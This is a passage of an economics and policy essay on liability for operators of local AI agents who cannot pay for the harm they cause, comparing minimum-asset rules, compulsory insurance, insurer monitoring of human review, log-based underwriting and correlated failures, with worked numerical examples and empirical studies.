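In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) modelled how much care people take when they cannot pay in full for the harm they cause. Suppose an operator can spend *x* on care, which lowers the probability *p*(*x*) of an accident that does harm *H*. The socially best level of care minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*H*, so spending more is worthwhile until another dollar prevents only a dollar of expected harm. An operator whose assets *A* are smaller than *H* can lose only *A*, so it minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*A*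 and stops when another dollar of care reduces its own expected loss by only a dollar. If *A* is a tenth of *H*, it stops when another dollar of care would still prevent about $10 of expected harm.

In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability like one that creates $30,000. In the model, people with very little money take no care under strict liability, and care rises with wealth from there.

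Limited assets also lead people to take up risky activities they should avoid. Shavell imagines an electricity company worth $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, because the company can lose no more than it has. The payments firm could make the same choice. Suppose the agent brings in $40,000 a month before any spending on review or damages. Without review, it does $60,000 of harm, so nobody should run it that way. But if victims can collect only $10,000 each, the firm pays out $20,000 and keeps the other $20,000.

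That calculation also overstates what the victims would collect, because it assumes each receives $10,000 when they would all be claiming on the same money. Suppose instead that the firm has one fixed sum to lose each month and that errors occur independently. It would then need about $42,000 before universal review saved it more than $20,000, even though a single error costs only $30,000. A firm can therefore have enough money to pay any one claim in full but too little to have the right incentive. An established business would also lose its future profits if it went bankrupt, whereas a hobbyist has no such business to protect.

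Shavell found the problem less severe under negligence, because proper care removes liability entirely, while under strict liability it only makes liability less likely. Review is worth its cost under strict liability once the most each victim can collect exceeds about $13,300, and under a perfectly enforced negligence rule once it exceeds $10,000. However, Shavell's model treats care as effort rather than spending. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that when care costs money, as a reviewer's wages do, people who cannot pay in full take more care under strict liability than under negligence. One reason is that a firm that loses everything under strict liability has in effect paid its reviewers with money its victims would have collected. A careful firm under negligence keeps its assets, so it bears the whole wage bill itself. It is therefore doubtful that negligence would work better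 for firms that pay for review.

People with few assets also have little reason to buy liability insurance. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. In Shavell's model, people whose wealth is below a certain level buy no cover, even if they dislike risk. Voluntary insurance will therefore tend not to cover the operators whose victims most need it.

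An operator who cannot pay poses a different problem from one who cannot be found, although both problems reduce the damages an operator expects to pay. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, separate the two, which earlier writers had often treated as one. In the operator's condition, insurance raises *A*, the amount available to pay a claim, but does little to raise *q*, the chance that anyone makes the operator pay, if the victim cannot find out whose agent did the damage.

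### Judgment-proof by circumstance and by design

Many people who run local agents probably could not pay a large claim. An agent's permissions do not depend on its owner's wealth, so someone with a few thousand dollars in savings can give an agent access to an employer's customer records. For some hobbyists, the $30,000 of hardware that OpenClaw recommends for comfortable local use may be among the most valuable things a court could seize. Bankruptcy law often protects pensions and at least part of a home's value.

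Small firms can have the same problem on a larger scale. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2024) describes young companies that sell automated legal advice. Such a company can serve thousands of users at low cost, but one systematic error could harm many of them at once, and its assets might cover very little of the damage. An ordinary small law firm has less of this problem because its lawyers can handle only a limited number of cases.

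A rich firm can also limit what victims can collect by running the agent through a separate company with few assets. The payments firm might put $10,000 into a new company and pay it a monthly fee to run the agent. Owners normally lose only what they have invested in a company, so victims could reach the $10,000 but not the parent's assets, unless a court disregarded the separation between the two companies. Hiring a thinly funded contractor to run the agent would have much the same effect.

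There is some evidence that liability pushes firms to put their assets out of reach, for example by moving dangerous work into a separate company. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, considered workplace hazards that cause disease many years after exposure. The damages can be enormous, and the delay gives a firm time to shield its assets. Ringleb and Wiggins ran a regression on the entry of small firms into the US economy between 1967 and 1980, when liability rules were changing. They link those changes to substantial shifts in how fast small corporations entered risky sectors, and they conclude that divestiture may be a significant problem.

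The evidence is indirect, because the number of new small firms does not show why people founded them. Some firms may have been better at the work or subject to lighter regulation. Most agent errors also surface within months, unlike the harm from slow-acting chemicals, so operators have less time to move money. But moving an agent into a shell company is far easier than moving a chemical process, since it may take little more than a registration form and a new laptop.

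*Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) tracked oil and gas wells, which someone must eventually plug to prevent pollution. According to a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), the data cover hundreds of thousands of wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas from 1992 to 2023. Plugging a well typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000. About 8% of wells change operators in a typical year, and low-value wells tend to go to smaller firms. Five years after a transfer, wells that had stopped producing were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged than wells that had not changed hands. Wells that went from a large firm to a small one were about 9 points less likely to have been plugged than wells that a large firm kept.

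The pattern is what one would expect if some sellers were passing their clean-up bills to buyers who would never pay them, though there are other possible explanations. Armitage and colleagues recognise that small firms may buy old wells because their lower running costs let them keep a well operating for longer. Sellers might also choose to sell wells that nobody would have plugged soon anyway.

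One response is to hold a wealthier party liable for harm the operator causes. Shavell's suggestions include holding a parent company liable for its subsidiary, or a main contractor liable for a small firm working on its project. This puts both parties' assets at risk. It improves care most directly when the wealthier party can observe what the operator does, as a firm could if its contract gave it access to the agent's logs. It doesn't help with a hobbyist who has no parent company or client.

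### Minimum assets or compulsory insurance

A legislature can instead bar people from the activity unless they have access to enough money to pay for an accident. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares two ways of doing this. A minimum-asset rule requires operators to own a certain amount. A compulsory insurance rule requires their assets and insurance cover together to reach a certain amount, so someone with little money can take part by buying a policy.

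A minimum-asset rule keeps out the people who would take the least care, but it also keeps out people who should take part because their gain would exceed the harm they would probably cause. For this reason, Shavell finds that the best threshold is always below the full amount of the harm. Someone who owns almost enough to pay for an accident already has almost the right incentives, so excluding them achieves very little and sacrifices whatever they would have gained. The rule does not change how much care people above the threshold take.

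Compulsory insurance makes people pay in advance for harm that they could not pay for afterwards. Shavell gives the example of someone with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Uninsured, this person faces an expected liability of $1,000. With $500,000 of cover, they pay a premium of $5,000, which may persuade them that the activity is not worth it. If the premium depends on how careful they are, reducing the chance of an accident by a tenth of a percentage point saves them $500, compared with $100 without cover.

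That last step requires an insurer that can observe care. Shavell proves that the best insurance rule beats the best asset rule if insurers can do so. If they cannot, insurance reduces care. Someone who could have paid the claim now has an insurer to pay most of it, which is ordinary moral hazard, while someone whom the claim would bankrupt anyway has less to lose after paying the premium. A person with $200,000 in assets who pays a $30,000 premium, for example, has only $170,000 left to lose.

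This second effect can stop people taking care. In one of Shavell's examples, restated here in thousands of dollars, an accident costs $100,000, and spending $2,490 on care lowers its probability from 15% to 10%. For someone with $50,000, care saves an expected $2,500, so it is just worthwhile. If they must buy enough insurance to bring their cover and remaining assets to about $87,000, the premium leaves them with less than $46,340. Care then saves them less than $2,320, which is less than it costs, so they stop taking it. If they had instead been required to hold assets of $50,000, they could have taken part in the activity and would still have had an incentive to take care.

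Compulsory insurance can also be better than a minimum asset requirement when insurers observe nothing. Suppose an activity has a 10% chance of causing $100,000 of harm, however careful people are. Two-thirds of people would gain $5,000 from it and the rest would gain $15,000, so only the second group should take part. To deter the first group, the asset minimum would have to be $50,000, which would also exclude anyone in the second group who owns less. Full insurance would cost $10,000, which would deter the first group while letting in everyone in the second who can afford the premium.

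Unsupervised agents seem closer to the first example, because review makes a large difference to the risk. For operators who cannot pay for the harm they cause, an insurance mandate would therefore act mainly as a charge on using agents at all if premiums did not depend on review.

Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, changed Shavell's model so that care reduces the size of the harm instead of its probability. They concluded, more harshly than Shavell, that it can then be best to ban the activity completely for people who could not pay for the harm. An operator with $50,000 gains nothing by reducing a possible loss from $1 million to $500,000, since either would take everything it has. This problem affects several of the most useful precautions with agents, such as capping the size of payments or limiting how many accounts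 an agent can reach, because they reduce the size of the harm.

### When the insurer can see the reviewer

Suppose that the law requires the payments firm to insure every claim in full, and that premiums equal expected claims, with nothing added for expenses or profit. An insurer that can tell whether the firm reviews its payments will charge $15,000 a month if it does and $60,000 if it does not. The $45,000 difference equals the expected monthly harm that review prevents, so the firm has the same incentive to review payments as a firm rich enough to pay every claim itself.

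If the insurer cannot tell whether the firm reviews the agent's work, it has to charge the same premium either way. The firm then saves nothing by reviewing, so it stops. The insurer expects this and charges $60,000.

| Situation | Firm's monthly cost with review | Firm's monthly cost without review | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance, firm can pay in full | $35,000 | $60,000 | Review |
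| No insurance, victims collect at most $10,000 each | $25,000 | $20,000 | No review |
| Full insurance, insurer observes review | $35,000 | $60,000 | Review |
| Full insurance, insurer cannot observe review | $80,000 | $60,000 | No review |

If the agent earns $40,000 a month and the insurer can observe review, the firm will run the agent with a reviewer and make $5,000. If the insurer cannot observe review, the premium is $60,000 and the firm will give up the agent. That is better for strangers than the uninsured firm in the second row, which does $60,000 of harm a month, but it loses an agent that was worth running under supervision. A mandate can therefore shut out careful operators as well as careless ones when insurers cannot observe review.

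A deductible would make the operator bear part of each loss whatever the insurer can see, but it would have to exceed about $13,300 a claim to make review worthwhile, and a firm with $10,000 could not pay that. Deductibles therefore work on operators who have money, who are not the main reason for compulsory insurance. For poor operators, nearly all of the incentive has to come from the premium or from conditions in the policy. Both depend on what the insurer can find out about an agent on someone else's computer, which the next section discusses.

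Compulsory insurance is harder to evade through a shell company than a minimum-asset rule is. A subsidiary with $10,000 would pay the same premium as its parent for the same agent, so the parent would gain little by setting it up. Under a minimum-asset rule, the parent can withdraw the money after the subsidiary passes the check, unless somebody keeps checking the subsidiary's assets.

### What happened to small drillers in Texas

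The best evidence on such a mandate comes from *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019), a study of oil and gas producers in Texas. Small producers could damage groundwater or abandon wells and then go bankrupt, leaving others with the cost. In June 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every producer to post a bond or similar security. With a surety bond, another company promises to pay the state if the producer fails to. Premiums depended on a producer's ability to cover environmental costs and on its safety record (*Risky business*, American Economic Association, 2019).

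Texas phased in the rule over a year, which made its effects easier to measure. Each producer had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003, in a month the state regulator had already assigned. Boomhower could therefore compare producers that already had a bond with similar ones that did not yet need one, as well as outcomes before and after the change. In the online appendix, Boomhower estimates the share of firms that left the industry in each March-to-February year.

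| Size of firm | Left in 2001 | Left in 2002, as the rule took effect | Left in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

The smallest 80% of firms also cut their output by about 5% on average when they became bonded. In the years before and after, renewing a licence had no measurable effect on output. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records.

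The environment also benefited. Before the rule applied, departing firms left about 16 wells a month for someone else to plug. Afterwards they left about three. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 23%, mostly among small firms. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases from a well, fell by 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs, or by 51% with neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison. The blowout result is less secure because Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual firms and had to use statewide totals. Boomhower also checked the other Texas oil and gas rules from 2001 and 2002 and found them mostly procedural, which makes it less likely that one of them caused the improvement.

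The study is strong evidence that making small operators financially responsible can reduce harm. Some of the reduction came from bad operators leaving, and it is less clear how much came from firms taking more care. The distinction matters for the AI proposal because an operator who gives up an agent has not restored human sign-off to it.

The bonds were also small. A company with 100 wells had to post $250,000, or $2,500 a well, while plugging a well cost $20,000 to $40,000, according to the Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift*. This left the state badly exposed when larger companies failed, but the bonds' effect suggests that a requirement can change behaviour even when it covers far less than the full harm. Part of that effect may have come from having an outside company examine each producer before agreeing to back it.

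As with these wells, local agents have many small operators, strangers bear much of the risk, and a single accident can cost more than an operator owns. The difference is that Texas already had a list of its drillers, renewed their licences every year and could refuse anyone without a bond. A well also stays where it is, so an inspector can find it even after its owner has disappeared. Sureties could examine a safety record and estimate fairly well what plugging a well would cost.

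Nobody licenses people to run local agents. An operator can copy an agent to another machine in minutes, and its safety record is at best a folder of logs that the operator can delete. A Texas driller facing a bond requirement had to comply, leave, or produce illegally in full view of the regulator, but someone with a local agent could quietly continue without insurance. The Texas results therefore show roughly what a mandate might achieve among operators whom the state can identify, such as registered businesses that use agents on clients' money or data, and provide very little evidence about hobbyists.

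### Small operators and the cost of a mandate

The Texas evidence also partly supports the main objection to compulsory insurance, that it drives out small operators and favours large ones. Nearly three in ten of the smallest producers left in one year. Requiring insurance for local agents could exclude students, volunteers and new businesses, who have the most to gain from cheap automation.

The policy is meant to work partly by excluding some operators. If the payments firm is profitable only because its victims cannot collect, society loses nothing when it leaves the market. Before the mandate, a large competitor that paid for its own accidents was at a disadvantage, because the smaller firm could leave part of its accident costs to its victims.

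An insurance mandate would also exclude people who should be allowed to use agents. Shavell points out that the benefits of an activity are often not money, or arrive only later, so people may be unable to pay a premium even when they gain more than the harm they are likely to cause. A business can in principle borrow against its future earnings, so it is less likely to be wrongly excluded than a hobbyist who gains free time rather than income. The cost of selling and administering policies can exclude more people. Suppose an agent saves someone time worth $180 a year and has an expected harm of $50. If the policy costs the insurer $150 to sell and administer, the premium would be about $200, which is more than the time saved is worth, so a worthwhile use of the agent would stop. Large firms can often avoid that overhead because a firm whose assets already meet the requirement need not buy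 a policy.

A low minimum cover would exclude fewer people. In the payments example, cover of $15,000 per claim would still give the firm enough reason to keep its reviewer, provided the insurer can observe review. The premium would be $7,500 with review and $30,000 without, and the $22,500 saving exceeds the cost of review. The firm's premium would be half that for full cover, but victims could be left with up to half of their losses. With cover below about $13,300, the premium saving alone would no longer make universal review worthwhile.

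Pooled cover would spread the administrative cost. A trade association could buy one policy for its members, or home insurers could add agents to existing policies. But a pool that charges a flat fee does not reward supervision. Suppose half of the firms in a pool review their payments and half do not. Each pays a fee of $37,500, but the firms that review spend another $20,000 on doing so. Careful firms would subsidise careless ones until they left the pool or dropped their reviewers. Public funds have the same weakness. Some American states use them to pay people injured by uninsured drivers, which helps the victims but gives the drivers no reason to be careful.

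The most promising reply is to require insurance only for certain types of action. In Shavell's model, a minimum-asset rule is worthwhile only if the average gain from the activity is smaller than the harm expected when nobody takes any care, and the same condition is enough to justify an insurance requirement if insurers can observe care. An agent that sorts its owner's photographs almost certainly doesn't meet this condition, but one that moves other people's money without review may well do so. The payments agent does, with $40,000 of gains against $60,000 of harm. Operators would have some incentive to stay just under any threshold, for example by splitting a large payment into several small ones. A threshold based on what the agent has permission to do would be harder to evade than one based on each transaction.

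Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, also favours a narrow mandate, but for a few major AI developers, who would insure against catastrophic losses through a specialised insurer, ideally one they own jointly. Trout argues against a broad, shallow mandate. Requiring everyone with a local agent to carry insurance would be broad, and low minimum cover would make it shallow. A mandate limited to businesses whose agents handle clients' money or sensitive records would be closer to Trout's advice.

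Even then, the case for financial requirements depends on who the victims are. Shavell argues that such requirements tend to do more harm than good when the people at risk are a firm's own customers, because customers who understand the risk will pay more for a safer service. On that view, the accountant's client needs less protection than a stranger. Amir and colleagues give a reason to doubt this, at least for legal advice, because people who cannot afford a lawyer are poorly placed to judge whether an AI system has made a legal mistake. They want providers to insure against such mistakes.

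However, they want to make mandatory human oversight unnecessary, because they think such oversight makes legal help too expensive. Premiums would depend on how well the service performs, whether or not a lawyer checks its advice. An insurer concerned only with claims would probably agree with them wherever a lawyer costs more than the mistakes the lawyer would catch.

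## How insurers price and monitor autonomous agents

Once an insurer has sold a policy, it gains from anything that prevents claims, whether that is a human reviewer who signs off on the agent's actions, a cap on payments or a better model. Compulsory insurance would therefore keep the reviewer in place only if the insurer could see that the reviewer prevents claims and charged less as a result.

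### Insurers as private regulators

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurance can make people more careful, although economists usually expect the opposite. Their reason was that an insurer turns the vague threat of a lawsuit into specific precautions, each with a price. The Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, a shorter version of their article, explains the insurer's incentive to do this. An insurer that finds a cheap precaution can require it, cut premiums by more than the precaution costs and win customers from its rivals. Once a customer has paid the premium, the insurer also keeps what it would have paid out for each accident avoided.

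A safety regulator usually has to require a precaution of everyone or of no one, whereas an insurer can offer a discount and let each customer decide. In the payments example, review prevents $4.50 of harm per payment. If an insurer took $4.50 off the premium for each reviewed payment, a firm that could review a payment for $2 would accept and one that needed $6 would decline, so each would review only if doing so cost less than the harm it prevented.

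Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 that this expects too much of insurers. They accept that insurers work to limit moral hazard, but they think most of that work only undoes some of the carelessness that insurance itself causes, rather than making people more careful than they would be without it. A payments firm rich enough to pay every claim already has a reason to employ its reviewer. If it buys full cover and the insurer monitors it perfectly, it ends up reviewing exactly as much as before.

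Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), tries to work out when each side is right. He starts with how careful people are before they buy insurance. They may be less careful if they cannot pay for the harm they cause, are overconfident or expect a government bailout. Insurance adds moral hazard, which grows with the amount of cover, so it reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh that hazard. The less careful people were to begin with, the more room there is for improvement. A payments firm that can pay only $10,000 a claim was not reviewing anything, so insurance can hardly make it less careful.

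Trout's account suggests that insurers could do a lot to make operators of local agents more careful, because the market does little when the people harmed are strangers rather than customers who can take their business elsewhere. But he finds much less potential where the risks are small (a $200 premium will not pay for an engineer's visit), which helps explain why he prefers a narrow mandate for catastrophic risk to a broad, shallow one.

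### Discounts, audits and refused claims

The simplest reward for supervision is a lower premium. Trout and colleagues report that nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports, and that cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for very good security. American anaesthetists who adopted practices drawn from pooled malpractice claims paid 15% to 25% less in premiums.

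Discounts of that size would not be enough to keep the payments firm reviewing every payment. Its premium without review would be $60,000 a month if the insurer charged only for expected claims. A 25% discount would be worth $15,000, but reviewing every payment costs $20,000. The table compares a flat 25% discount for "human oversight" with one equal to the claims each method prevents.

| What the firm does | Monthly cost | Claims prevented | Net gain with a flat 25% discount | Net gain with an accurate discount |
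|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs every payment without reading it | $500 | $0 | $14,500 | −$500 |
| Reviews the riskiest tenth | $2,000 | $27,000 | $13,000 | $25,000 |
| Reviews everything | $20,000 | $45,000 | −$5,000 | $25,000 |

Under the flat discount, the token signature is the best choice and full review is the worst. An insurer that asks only whether a person approves the agent's actions would therefore create the same problem as the split liability rule. The insurer has to know how well the supervision works to price it properly.

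Insurers can get some of that knowledge from the customer's own claims record. The payments firm would have about 24 errors a year without review and six with it, so an insurer would notice within months if the reviewers had stopped paying attention. This does not work for the accountant with a one-in-200 chance of a claim each year. That accountant has about a 95% chance of going ten years without a claim, and one who is twice as likely to have a claim each year still has about a 90% chance. Workers' compensation insurance shows a similar pattern. According to the Cato Institute article, there is some direct evidence that basing premiums on past claims has improved workplace safety, especially at larger firms.

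Insurers can also test customers instead of waiting for accidents. An insurer could plant false payments, measure how many the firm's reviewers catch, and charge $15,000 a month for a 75% catch rate and $24,000 for a 60% rate. Each extra percentage point would save the firm $600 a month. A test with 100 planted payments would leave the right premium uncertain by about $5,000 either way, but would still be far better than a questionnaire. The method suits a firm with thousands of similar actions a month, but would cost too much for someone whose whole premium is $200 a year.

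A policy can also make review a condition of cover. Ben-Shahar and Logue point out that insurers often accept what applicants say and investigate only those who later make a claim, because checking every customer in advance is expensive. If the applicant lied about something important, the insurer can cancel the policy and refuse to pay.

The threat of refusing claims does little to deter operators with little money. Suppose the payments firm pays the $15,000 premium for a reviewed agent and then secretly stops reviewing, which saves it $20,000 a month. It now makes two errors a month, and the insurer refuses a claim whenever it discovers that nobody reviewed the payment. A firm that could pay its victims in full would risk up to $60,000 a month, so it would lose money by cheating if the insurer discovered the missing review after more than a third of errors. A firm that could pay only $10,000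 a claim would risk at most $20,000 a month, so it could not lose by cheating even if the insurer always found out. The insurer could refuse to renew the policy, and the firm would then lose its agent, but the supervised agent earned it only $5,000 a month.

Refusing a claim also leaves the victim unpaid, which defeats one purpose of compulsory insurance. A mandate would probably have to follow the British law on automated vehicles, making the insurer pay the victim first and then letting it try to recover the money from the policyholder. An insurer that knew it could recover very little would have more reason to check before selling the policy.

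### Fuel tanks, cars and cyberattacks

The best evidence that risk-based premiums reduce harm comes from underground fuel tanks. American tank owners have to show that they can pay to clean up leaks, and many states helped them with public funds that charged no more for riskier tanks. Michigan closed its fund to new claims in 1995, so owners had to use private insurers, who charged according to risk. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White (2011) estimated that the change cut leaks by more than 20%, preventing over 3,000 leaks in eight years and saving more than $400 million. Owners closed or replaced leak-prone tanks before the tanks failed.

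This strongly supports charging by risk, but Yin and colleagues compared private insurance with a public fund, not with having no insurance. An insurer can also learn a lot about a tank from its age and construction, neither of which changes quickly, whereas an operator can switch off an agent's approval prompts the day after the insurer's inspection.

Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) studied traffic deaths in the American states from 1970 to 1998, when many states made car insurance compulsory or adopted no-fault laws, which limit drivers' liability for accidents. They found that wider insurance led to more deaths, as moral hazard would predict, and estimated that no-fault laws increased deaths by about 6%. The study therefore supports using liability to deter unsupervised use of AI agents, but casts doubt on compulsory insurance as a deterrent. People seem to take more care when they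 are liable, and making them insure can reduce that care.

Insurers now have tools they lacked for most of that period. The Institute for Law & AI mentions telematics, devices that record how a customer drives, as one way for car insurers to discourage excessive risks. An agent's log could serve the same purpose if the insurer has access to an accurate one.

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent because it also concerns software that changes quickly and safeguards that are hard to inspect. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue that cyber insurance has done little to make customers safer. Companies did not have to report most attacks, so insurers had little data. Insurers did not foresee the surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and they doubled or tripled many premiums. They mostly assessed customers with long questionnaires,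 which often failed to capture how a company had set up its safeguards. They then based the premium on the company's revenue and industry, so companies were often not rewarded for improving their security.

Cyber insurers could have inspected customers better, but brokers and customers resisted, and an insurer that insisted could lose business to one that did not. Insurers also struggled to learn from their own claims. The lawyers they supplied after an attack sometimes did not want a record of which safeguards had been in place, because an opponent might use it in court. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to have the same trouble, and to do more to limit customers' liability than to reduce their risk. They make an exception for harms such as driverless-car crashes, which are visible and could be frequent enough to model.

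Trout and colleagues are more hopeful. They compare cyber insurers by loss ratio, the share of premiums paid out in claims. The best-performing 25% of insurers consistently had loss ratios more than 20% below the market's, and the gap between them and the worst-performing 25% widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, during the ransomware surge. They also cite a survey of German businesses in which losses at insured firms rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy.

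These figures show that some insurers are much better at their business than others, but not that they made anyone safer. An insurer can achieve a low loss ratio by accepting only careful customers, and careful firms may be more likely to buy insurance. The German comparison has the same weakness. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that scholars are generally sceptical that cyber insurers have reduced harm, and on this evidence the sceptics have the better case.

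For an insurer, monitoring human sign-off seems more like monitoring cyber security than monitoring fuel tanks. The insurer can ask which approval mode an operator uses, much as it can ask whether a company has a firewall. But whether the reviewer reads what they approve is the kind of detail that cyber insurance questionnaires missed.

### Pricing an agent from its log

Xu and colleagues propose replacing the questionnaire with the agent's log. Their method, trace-economic underwriting, uses the trace, a record of everything the agent did during a task, to decide whom to insure and at what price. The insured unit is a single logged episode: one customer, one task and one trace. They reason that an insurer cannot set a sensible price from the model's name, because the same command may be harmless in a test folder and ruinous in a company's accounts.

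The method first sorts each step in the log into a type, such as reading, writing, deleting or making a payment. It then scores the step on whether anyone could undo it, how much it could affect, how uncertain it was, how late in the task it came and how clearly an investigator could attribute a loss to it. The score for irreversibility multiplies the others, so an action that only reads a file scores zero however many files it reads. Finally, the method combines the scores with what the customer has at stake and the terms of the policy. For a harm of size *H*, the expected claim is

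*p* × *v* × (1 − *r*) × min(max(*H* − *D*, 0), *M*)

Here *p* is the chance of a claim, *v* is a discount for doubt about whether the agent caused the loss, *r* is the share the customer has agreed to bear, *D* is the deductible and *M* is the most the insurer will pay. If the harm could vary in size, the insurer averages over the possible amounts. The premium is the expected claim plus a margin and a charge for the worst 5% of outcomes.

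The same calculation determines when a person should step in. Review is worthwhile to the insurer if it prevents more in claims than it costs, just as it is worthwhile to the operator if it saves the operator more than it costs. Suppose the payments firm has a policy with a $5,000 deductible and a $20,000 limit, and that *v* is 1 and *r* is 0. A wrong payment then costs the insurer $20,000. Review cuts the expected claim from $4 to $1 per payment, so it is worth its $2 cost. If the limit were only $10,000, review would prevent $1.50 in expected claims, and the insurer would let the payment through unreviewed. Review would still prevent $4.50 in expected harm to victims, but the insurer's rule counts only the losses the policy covers.

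Xu and colleagues tested the pricing on 25,000 simulated episodes. When everyone who used the same product was charged the same premium, the premium differed from the expected claim by an average of $17,700. Using the trace together with the customer and the task cut the error to $569. The close fit is partly built into the simulation, because the simulated losses come from rules that use much the same information as the price. The flat premium was also a weak baseline, since it overcharged low-risk customers by $17,000 to $20,000 an episode, and few people with so little at stake would pay that.

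Tests on real logs of coding agents better show how well an insurer can judge risk from a trace. Given one dangerous run and one safe one, the score would rank the dangerous run as riskier about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network trained on the raw sequence of actions reached about 68%. Xu and colleagues prefer their own score because a customer or claims investigator can see how it was reached, which is sensible because insurers have to justify refusals. Still, an insurer relying on a signal this weak will often misjudge individual runs. An expert audit left 295 of 300 of the method's loss labels unchanged, which suggests that the rules are reasonable but does not show that the dollar amounts are right.

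On 1,000 of these real logs, the method reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%, entirely by stopping or reviewing risky actions. Accurate premiums alone did not change the worst losses, because a premium only moves a loss from one party to another. A higher premium might make a customer more careful, but the test did not include that response. The reduction depends on somebody being able to halt the agent before the action takes effect, so the insurer's rule has to run inside the operator's system.

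### Insurance as a reason to remove the reviewer

Xu and colleagues ask when an agent can profitably work without a person reviewing everything by default, and they object to oversight "retained as a default liability shield". Under their rule, people would have reviewed fewer than one in five coding runs. A firm that reviewed every run because its managers feared an uninsured loss could buy insurance and stop reviewing the rest.

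The payments firm could reach the same point. Suppose a better model made errors so rare that human review cost more than it saved on an accurately priced premium. Without insurance, a cautious manager might still keep the reviewers to avoid blame for a rare disaster. With a policy, the manager would have a fixed price for the risk and a document showing that an insurer had accepted it. Insurance would then help remove people from decisions because it priced the risk correctly.

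The method also needs an agent with a defined role, meaning a fixed kind of task, limited permissions and a history of similar runs. Xu and colleagues support this with a theorem that the number of past episodes an insurer needs before the trace improves its prices grows in proportion to the number of features the insurer has to track. A role limits the number of features by limiting what the agent can do and for how long. An unrestricted agent has no such limit that an insurer could check, so Xu and colleagues conclude that general-purpose agents are not insurable as such.

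A typical OpenClaw set-up is close to what these insurers exclude. The same agent may sort photographs in the morning and answer a client's email in the afternoon, and its owner can add a skill at any time. The operator could often make it safer by narrowing its role, without anyone having to approve its actions. For example, if Chris Boyd's news-digest agent had been able to message only him, it could not have spammed his contacts. An insurer would probably prefer that limit to having a person approve each message, because the limit costs almost nothing and people get tired.

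### When many agents fail together

Insurance works best when customers' losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 operators like the accountant, each with a one-in-200 chance a year of a $40,000 claim. It can expect about 50 claims a year, usually between 36 and 64, at an average total cost of $2 million. If there is also a one-in-100 chance each year that a faulty update makes every agent cause such a loss at once, the average cost per policy rises from $200 to about $600, and the insurer needs access to $400 million in case that happens.

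Selling more policies does not help, because total claims in a bad year grow with the number of customers. Xu and colleagues show that, in general, the variance of the average claim never falls below *s*(1 − *s*) times the square of the difference between the average claims in years with and without a shared failure, where *s* is the chance of such a failure. In the example, the standard deviation stays near $4,000 per policy, about 20 times the normal expected claim. In their simulations, charging in full for the worst outcomes raised the share of cases in which premiums covered claims and costs from 4.5% to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought the policies.

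Trout and colleagues think shared failures are a serious risk because three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments. A defect in one model could affect thousands of policyholders at once. Even one customer can produce a cluster of claims. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, gives the example of a badly calibrated AI vision system on a production line, which could pass an entire defective batch before anyone noticed.

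Fully local agents are less exposed to an outage or a sudden change at a model company, since a downloaded model stays the same until the operator replaces it. But many of them share the same OpenClaw code and popular skills, so one malicious skill can compromise many installations. Trout and colleagues note that rapid patching limits this kind of risk in hosted systems, but nobody can patch a model that someone else has downloaded.

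Human reviewers can limit correlated failures, so insurers have a reason to value them beyond their average catch rate. Trout and colleagues observe that employees can be tricked too, but nobody updates all their minds at once. If a faulty model sends wrong payments at 1,000 firms, reviewers at many of them will probably notice and can warn the others. An insurer might therefore give a larger discount for human review than the claims it prevents in a normal year would justify. The case for a larger discount is weaker for defects subtle enough to fool most people, such as the silent coding errors that participants in earlier experiments missed.

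For now, insurers mainly respond by setting low coverage limits and excluding losses that start with a failure at the company supplying the model. That exclusion could remove most of the cover an operator needs, because when an agent invents an account number, its model has arguably failed. To apply the exclusion, a claims investigator would have to rerun the agent's prompts on the model alone and check whether the operator's own set-up caused the mistake. This is easier with a local model because the operator can keep the exact version that failed.

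### Insurers are excluding AI

Until recently, most insurance for AI was unintended, because ordinary business policies did not mention AI and so covered many of the losses it caused. Insurance lawyers call this "silent AI". Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was of this kind as of March 2026. The premiums for these policies did not depend on whether a business used agents or whether anyone supervised them.

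Insurers have begun to close the gap, as they did with "silent" cover for hacking about 20 years ago. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes them:

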